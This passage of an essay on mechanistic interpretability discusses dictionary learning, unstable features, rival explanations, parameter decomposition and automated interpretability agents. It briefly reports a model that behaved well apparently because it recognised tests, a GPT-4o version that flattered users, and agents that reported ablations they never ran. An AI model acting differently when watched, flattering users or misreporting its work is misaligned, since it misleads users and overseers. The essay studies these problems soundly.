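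Some of the error comes from information that the dictionary misses altogether. Leask and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 latents, but nothing similar in one of 768. On inputs that activated this latent, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.589 higher than on other inputs, twice the increase for the larger dictionary.

Replacing the activations x with their reconstruction x̂ keeps what the latents describe and removes the rest, which is the reconstruction error. If this error were conditionally irrelevant, the model would predict just as well after the replacement, but it predicts worse. The error could still be irrelevant to a particular behaviour, such as choosing "Mary", but researchers would have to test that behaviour separately.

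### Splitting and combining

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, was an early reason to doubt that dictionaries would provide such a set. For example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

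Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by inserting latents from a larger one into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. They found many latents of each kind, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

They then asked whether the latents in large dictionaries were atomic. They trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The pieces explained only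 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the results show that many latents are partly composite but don't establish that the pieces themselves are atomic.

This happens because the training objective favours sparsity. If a layer encodes three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. A larger dictionary may therefore be sparser without describing more accurately how the network works.

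### Different runs, different directions

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them.

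The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Removing unstable latents barely affected either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for their being active less often. The labels of unstable latents also tended to concern surface details, such as fragments of words. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents to about 8 percent, but no further. A version with a sparsity penalty had almost none, but it explained only 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the main version at similar sparsity.

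Measuring stability also detects a failure that labeling latents does not. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still had latents that scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, but few of those latents reappeared from run to run. We may therefore learn little about the network from a latent with a plausible label.

The directions of the unstable latents fall in much the same subspace in every run, so these latents are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a shared plane and gave each of the other 80 its own direction. The autoencoders recovered those 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An autoencoder can describe activity in a plane with many different sets of directions,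 and which set it finds depends on where training starts.

This suggests treating the subspace as the unit when its individual directions are unstable. But in GPT-2, the effective dimension of the unstable latents was about 60 percent of the layer's, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. A subspace that large is reproducible partly because it contains so much of the layer, and nobody could give it a single role. Smaller reproducible subspaces inside it would be more useful, if researchers can find them. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their artificial example shows how instability can arise, and that unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

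### Explanations that pass the same tests

Instability might be limited to autoencoders. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation of a given behaviour, a property they called identifiability, after the statistical term.

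Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to each subnetwork's neurons in every way that fitted the activations, which gave an average of 536 interpretations per subnetwork. They also searched for places in the network where each of two candidate algorithms would pass the interchange test. Both passed perfectly, in 159 placements in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

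These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations, and some of the 85 subnetworks may differ only by a harmless extra connection. But two different algorithms that pass the same test do conflict. Sutter and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect such conflicts in large networks too, at least when the alignment map is unrestricted.

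A single direction can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute that began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that intervening on a subspace may activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the network does not normally use. Suppose a feature is either +1 or −1. Neurons 1 and 3 both encode it, but no later component uses neuron 1's activation. Neuron 2 is always 0. The output is 2a₂ + a₃, where a₂ and a₃ are the activations of neurons 2 and 3.

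| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Base, with neurons 1 and 2 from the source | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, with only their shared direction (1, 1) from the source | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The last intervention changes only the average of neurons 1 and 2, from −0.5 to +0.5. The output flips because the intervention sets neuron 2 to a value it never normally has, not because this direction carries the feature to the output. Replacing both neurons entirely has no effect on the output.

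Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose search method had been criticized, replied in 2024 that explanations of this kind still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the explanation's purpose resolves the dispute. They are right if the purpose is only to control the output. But if the question is why the network gave its answer on an ordinary input, citing the direction (1, 1) is a mistake, because the feature reached the output through neuron 3. Researchers who tried to complete the account by tracing the underlying mechanism would find no normal route from the feature to neuron 2, so their findings would not fit the explanation.

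Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well as the parts it cites.

### Parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition builds in a requirement of this sort. An autoencoder describes the activations that a layer passes on but not the weights that computed them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up the weights themselves. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that meet three criteria:

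- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means using few layers and few directions.

The triangle shows how this differs from dividing a network into neurons. Its weight matrix W has one column for each feature, so W is the sum of three matrices, each with one of those columns and zeros elsewhere. Removing the matrix for feature 3 changes the readings only when feature 3 is present. Neuron 1 has weights in all three matrices, so dividing the network into neurons could not produce them. Dividing W this way does not remove interference, though.

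The method finds such components by training. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top contributors, and adjusts the components so that this reduced network matches the original. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks whose right answers they thought they knew. It recovered the features of a network like the triangle, the separate functions of a network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and functions spread over more than one layer. The second result is less convincing now that Bhagat and colleagues have traced that network's advantage to the mixing of its inputs.

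Larger models needed methods that use less compute. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model with induction heads and found parts of GPT-2 small's weights that correspond to "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and on average the model needed only 205 of them at each position in a text.

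Bushnaq and colleagues also made the test stricter. They require that the model still work when any combination of the supposedly idle subcomponents is removed, wholly or partly, and they train against the most damaging combinations they can find. Removing all of them together is too weak a test, because two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing only one of them would do harm that removing both would hide. If the stricter requirement holds, a group studying the active subcomponents on some input can ignore the idle ones, whatever state those are in, which is close to what a division of labour needs.

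So far, redrawing the units has restored autonomy only roughly. With random partial removals, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training. With only the important subcomponents left in place, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, roughly what the original had reached after 8 to 12 percent. The decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of a deliberate search for harmful combinations of removals, but failed completely by 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should survive every such attack, but they do not claim that theirs survives enough of them.

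Bushnaq and colleagues' results also bear on whether attention heads are good units. The subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads, and the ones they examined had specific roles. If GPT-2 small is similar, "this head copies names" may describe one head's part in a job that several heads share. The three Name Movers and their backups would fit this.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and say that a network without modularity could not be decomposed. Their method looks for modules but does not guarantee that any exist. Training would produce a set of subcomponents either way, so the loss figures are more informative than the existence of that set.

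Another option is to train the separation into the network from the start. In late 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut each model down to the parts it needed for simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and many of their neurons had roles that were easy to state. However, a model of a given size becomes less capable as its weights become sparser. Larger models recover some of this capability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The work is good evidence that a language model can have neurons with separate roles, but it is not evidence that ordinary models have them. The need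 to force weights to zero suggests that ordinary training does not favour such neurons.

### One decomposition or several

Braun and colleagues speak of ground-truth mechanisms and of carving a network at its joints, and they hold that the shortest description of the weights is the best. On this view, if two dictionaries disagree, at least one is wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues are more careful, noting that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

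Williams and colleagues extend their doubts about a single true decomposition to feature splitting. If the best decomposition depends on the researcher's aims, as their explanatory pluralism implies, a dictionary with one latent for dogs need not conflict with a dictionary that has a latent for each breed. Someone monitoring a model for broad topics may prefer the coarser one. This is a good answer to splitting, but it does not answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately fixed both the behaviour to explain and the standard for explaining it. A difference of purpose does not reconcile an account on which the network computes OR at some step with one on which it computes AND at the same step.

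Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that directions with clear meanings make up the whole of a network's computation, an assumption both sides could accept. He thinks there is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks encode many features as directions. But a program may also contain a loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output and makes sense only to someone who knows the program. He also found latents in Pythia models that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although their top-activating texts suggested narrower roles. He concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that this may vary.

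Smith also worries that some knowledge may not correspond to any direction. A chess player must know how knights move, but this knowledge could consist of many habits of choosing moves, with no separate representation of the rule. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit. If a network's knowledge is tacit, there may be circuits to explain but no unit that encodes the rule, even in a larger dictionary.

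In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each model has only one ur-explanation, their term for the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own activations. But they allow for many useful explanations of the same model, and the best one for a given person also depends on what that person already understands and wants to do. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes, knowingly or not, that features are sparse and linear.

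Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize to new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. But its truth does not imply autonomy, because people might be able to understand a network only by studying many of its parts together, in which case no part could safely be treated as a black box. A unique ur-explanation would not settle Méloux and colleagues' question either, because the available tests may be unable to distinguish the one correct account from its rivals.

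### What non-uniqueness does to autonomy

Practical autonomy does not require a unique decomposition. Two groups that use the same dictionary can divide the work even if other dictionaries exist, because each latent is the same direction for both groups. One group can work out how a set of latents produces an answer while the other studies how the weights compute one of those latents. But they have to keep the same dictionary or show that their latents reappear in a new one. Gerasimov and colleagues made this somewhat easier by pooling directions that recurred across many runs into a more stable dictionary, with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

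Rival algorithms that pass the same tests are a harder case, because the group that opens the black box needs to know what to look for. If the two accounts predict different results for some new input or intervention, researchers can try it. If they agree about every possible input and intervention, they probably don't make different claims about the network, and either could describe the interface. The difficult case is when the accounts differ but nobody has found the test that separates them. Researchers can still divide the work then, as long as they treat the label as a hypothesis.

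Intellectual autonomy does not require uniqueness, because more than one set of higher-level variables can make the lower-level detail conditionally irrelevant. When several sets of directions describe a subspace equally well, the choice among them makes no difference to the network's output, so on Strevens's account an explanation should leave out that choice and cite the subspace. This kind of instability favors a more abstract explanation over one that adds the weights. Hu and colleagues make a related suggestion, citing work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while different heads carried it out. The stable unit may be a role in an algorithm rather than a particular direction.

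The greater threat to explanatory autonomy is that every current decomposition leaves out detail that affects the model's output. An autoencoder leaves out such detail as reconstruction error. Bushnaq and colleagues leave some out when they remove supposedly idle parts of the weights, because the model's predictions get worse. Agreeing on a single dictionary would not help if it had the same error. The omitted detail may not matter for a particular behaviour, which researchers can test by putting the error back, or restoring the idle parts, and checking whether that behaviour changes.

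## Which questions a black-boxed explanation can answer

A detail can be irrelevant to one question about a component and decisive for another. When the toy attention head from the earlier black-boxing example attends to "Mary", it adds 3.2 to the score for "Mary" and −0.1 to the score for "John". When it attends to "John", it adds 0.4 to the score for "Mary" and 2.7 to the score for "John". The label "copies the name it attends to" leaves out all four numbers.

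### Four questions about one head

| Question | Situation | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does it usually favour the right name? | All attention on "Mary" | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Why did it err on this input? | 45 percent on "Mary", 55 percent on "John" | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| What will it do with a rare name? | All attention on "Marie", whose vector is (0.9, 0.3) | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| What will an edit change? | All attention on "Mary", with w₁₁ changed from 3.2 to 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

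The label is enough to explain the usual case. The head attends to "Mary" and copies what it attends to, and any weights that satisfy the two inequalities given earlier would produce the same result. But researchers still have to check that this case is usual. For example, published work labeled head 2.6 in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that, in a test on 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

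In the second row, suppose the right answer was "John". The head gave "John" more of its attention, so anyone relying on the label would expect it to favour "John", but it slightly favoured "Mary". The inequalities cannot explain that result either, because they also hold for a head with 2.7 in place of 3.2 and zeros in place of 0.4 and −0.1, which would have favoured "John". The explanation has to mention that this head favours "Mary" whenever "Mary" gets more than about 41 percent of the attention, which depends on the sizes of the weights.

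A researcher who had tested only "Mary" and "John" would not know that the head responds to "Marie" by promoting "Mary". That response depends on how the network encodes uncommon inputs and which directions overlap. Average accuracy is a poor guide to such cases because rare inputs may be the ones where features coincide. In the layer that stored three features in two neurons, a description that was right for 98 percent of active features was wrong whenever a second feature was present.

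In the last row, an engineer has edited the head to stop it from promoting "Mary". The edit nearly works, reducing the head's preference for "Mary" from 3.3 to 0.1. But if the edited head attends to "Marie", it adds 0.12 to "Mary" and 0.72 to "John", which the engineer did not intend. Predicting an edit's effects requires knowing what else uses the same weights and, in a real network, whether later components will compensate.

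Some edits succeed without this knowledge. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what was happening inside the model. The DeepMind team says that a core difficulty is making sure the new behaviour is not just a side effect of the intervention. Researchers may need the omitted detail to find out what else an edit did, even if they can make the edit without it.

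### How a system works as a whole

Answers to separate questions about a network may not add up to an understanding of it, however many there are, if nobody connects them. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticize most research on explainable AI on these grounds. They say it follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a context where someone needs an explanation. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which input features mattered most to a classification. Another kind of method identifies a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but argue that they do not reveal how the system's internal structure produces its outputs, or how it will behave in new contexts.

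The main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would correctly identify what influenced the classification, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to the written word for it. This finding explained the error and made similar errors easy to predict.

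Kästner and Crook recommend coordinated discovery, as in the life sciences, where researchers combine several methods to find a system's parts and work out how they interact. They describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier:

1. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect.
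2. They traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input, and found that earlier neurons detected simple lines, which later ones combined into curves.
3. They considered the rival hypothesis that these neurons detected particular curved objects. Tests with artificial images counted against it, because the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill.
4. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did.

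The last step is especially relevant to black-boxing because it tests whether the descriptions of the parts fit together. A wrong description of an early neuron would probably have made the rebuilt circuit behave differently.

Strevens defends a division of labour in which each part contributes to one explanation, but Kästner and Crook criticize a strategy whose methods answer unrelated questions. Their argument therefore supports the condition that results must fit together, but it does not show that researchers should open every box. Kästner and Crook themselves say that a useful explanation need not go down to individual weights. They also regard the two approaches as complementary, and hold that the right mix depends partly on the questions being asked.

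### The case for working from the top down

In their commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should start from a network's higher-level properties. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that networks are complex systems, like weather and minds, and that inspecting their lower levels can be unnecessary or even misleading. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that how the parts are organized matters more than any one part.

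They also argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, a far simpler model could probably have done the same job. They add that years of work have produced little. In 2023, for example, researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

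The curve detectors are a partial answer to the argument from size. They involve more than 50,000 weights, yet Olah and colleagues could describe the algorithm in a few sentences and rebuild it from what they had learned. But curve detection is only a small part of what one image classifier does, so this does not show that a whole language model can be described briefly.

The comparison with the weather holds only if higher-level properties are enough to predict the behaviour, which is less likely in a trained network because its parts are not close to independent. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that compressing a model loses its edge cases, which are often where the risks arise. This is a good objection to relying on a short account of a circuit, but it applies equally to a short higher-level account. Their arguments are therefore more convincing for questions about usual behaviour than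 for questions about rare inputs.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because a mechanism can be described at many levels and the lower levels need not be more important or more real. The dispute is also partly about terminology. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or weakening those patterns. They present this method as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, while Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability.

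Other replies argue more directly for opening the box. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. He compares mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. This is a reason to want lower-level detail for questions about new conditions, even when a higher-level account has been accurate so far.

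In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists are willing to study. But he concedes that he has no success story in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not analyze any circuit. Potts would rely mainly on behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. His position fits the distinction between the four questions, because behavioural tests can reveal what a model usually does but cannot cover every rare input.

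### The same role, a different mechanism

A different objection to opening the box starts from multiple realizability. It can be put as follows:

1. A network can produce the same behaviour through different patterns of activation and different internal routes.
2. An account of one route is therefore an account of only one way in which the network can produce the behaviour.
3. Someone who understands that route may still be unable to predict or control the behaviour.

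Self-repair is evidence for the first step. When researchers disable the main heads, other components can take over copying names, so a different mechanism fills the same role.

Whether the argument favours the higher-level explanation again depends on the question. It does if someone asks why the network usually answers "Mary", because "something copies the name" stays true whichever heads do the copying. The argument has little force if someone asks why the network erred on one input. Only the route the network actually used on that input is relevant, and researchers can trace it even if other routes were available, much as one can explain why a steel peg stuck without considering wooden ones.

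The third step is a serious warning for engineers who edit networks, because removing one mechanism may leave the behaviour in place, and the higher-level description doesn't specify how many other mechanisms there are. This is a reason to keep looking inside the network for the others. Even when a substitute takes over the role, it may not work equally well on every input. A backup head might copy common names correctly but fail on rare ones, in which case the label would be true of both heads but the difference between them would matter.

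Kästner and Crook cite an argument by Cao and Yamins that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to converge on similar functional organization. If so, what researchers learn about one language model may carry over to others. Roles would also be more stable across models, though two models could still carry out the same role with different weights.

### Whether researchers divide the labour

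The defence of black-boxing assumes that someone else can open the box, as has happened with the Name Mover Heads. But much of the specialization in interpretability comes from researchers choosing different problems. Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now works on problems where its members have a comparative advantage over other safety researchers. It calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several". Gao, at OpenAI, still favours that approach.

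Groups that bet on rival approaches divide their labour in Kitcher's sense, but Strevens's argument depends on a different sense. For example, Gao and his colleagues found simple circuits in new models that they trained to have few connections. Gao guesses that the methods could extend to existing models, but until someone extends them, the results cannot fill in the black boxes in GPT-2 small, however well they explain the new models.

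Some questions are also hard to divide among groups. A comment on Gao's post argues that answering even a specific question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. For example, a group might correctly explain how one circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests without showing that no other part ever overrides that circuit. A good answer need not be perfect when the question is about usual behaviour. Imperfect answers are less adequate when someone wants to know whether a model will ever do something, because then the whole network is relevant and no group can safely leave the rest to others.

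### If boxes become cheap to open

Strevens's argument implies that black-boxing becomes less permissible if automated researchers make the boxes easy to open, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. How much less permissible it has become depends on what these systems can already do.

Barez and colleagues report that automation has spread from labelling single features to explaining circuits. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that looks for features, proposes competing explanations of them and tests these explanations on new prompts. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features have seemed incomprehensible to humans only because earlier methods allowed just one attempt to explain them.

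The most informative results on circuits come from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). The study used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the right explanation of each component was known. In one transformer, a layer of neurons marks every "x" in the input, and an attention head then computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An agent received the circuit and some examples, examined each component, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried again.

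The best model chose the right role from five broad categories for 79 percent of the 163 components, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common category. Another model correctly described the whole task for 83 percent of the circuits. The models did worse at describing components in detail, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started from reasonable hypotheses. Most failures came later, when they planned inadequate tests or wrote code that did not run. In a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

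These results may not carry over to harder cases, since the small circuits had fewer than two components on average. Results on famous circuits are harder to interpret. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six published analyses, but its language model showed signs of having memorized at least one of them. Letting the agent design its own experiments also did not consistently work better than giving the same model a fixed set of results to interpret.

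These agents mostly assign roles to components. The roles help explain a circuit that someone had treated as a single unit, but they don't explain how a head's weights implement copying. So far, automation has done more to make higher-level labels easy to produce than to supply the detail beneath them.

Checking the results also takes work. Chenhao Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), argues that the bottleneck has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they report. Some agents reported ablations that their code had not carried out. If people have to repeat an agent's experiments before relying on them, opening a black box still takes a lot of work. Even a reliable analysis may be too long for anyone to take in, which would still be a practical reason to use a shorter one.

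If analysing a network's components becomes easier, treating them as black boxes will become harder to justify for some questions than for others. Researchers who could get a trustworthy analysis of an attention head overnight would have little excuse for guessing how it treats rare names or how an edit would affect it. They could still leave out its exact weights when explaining why it usually favours "Mary".
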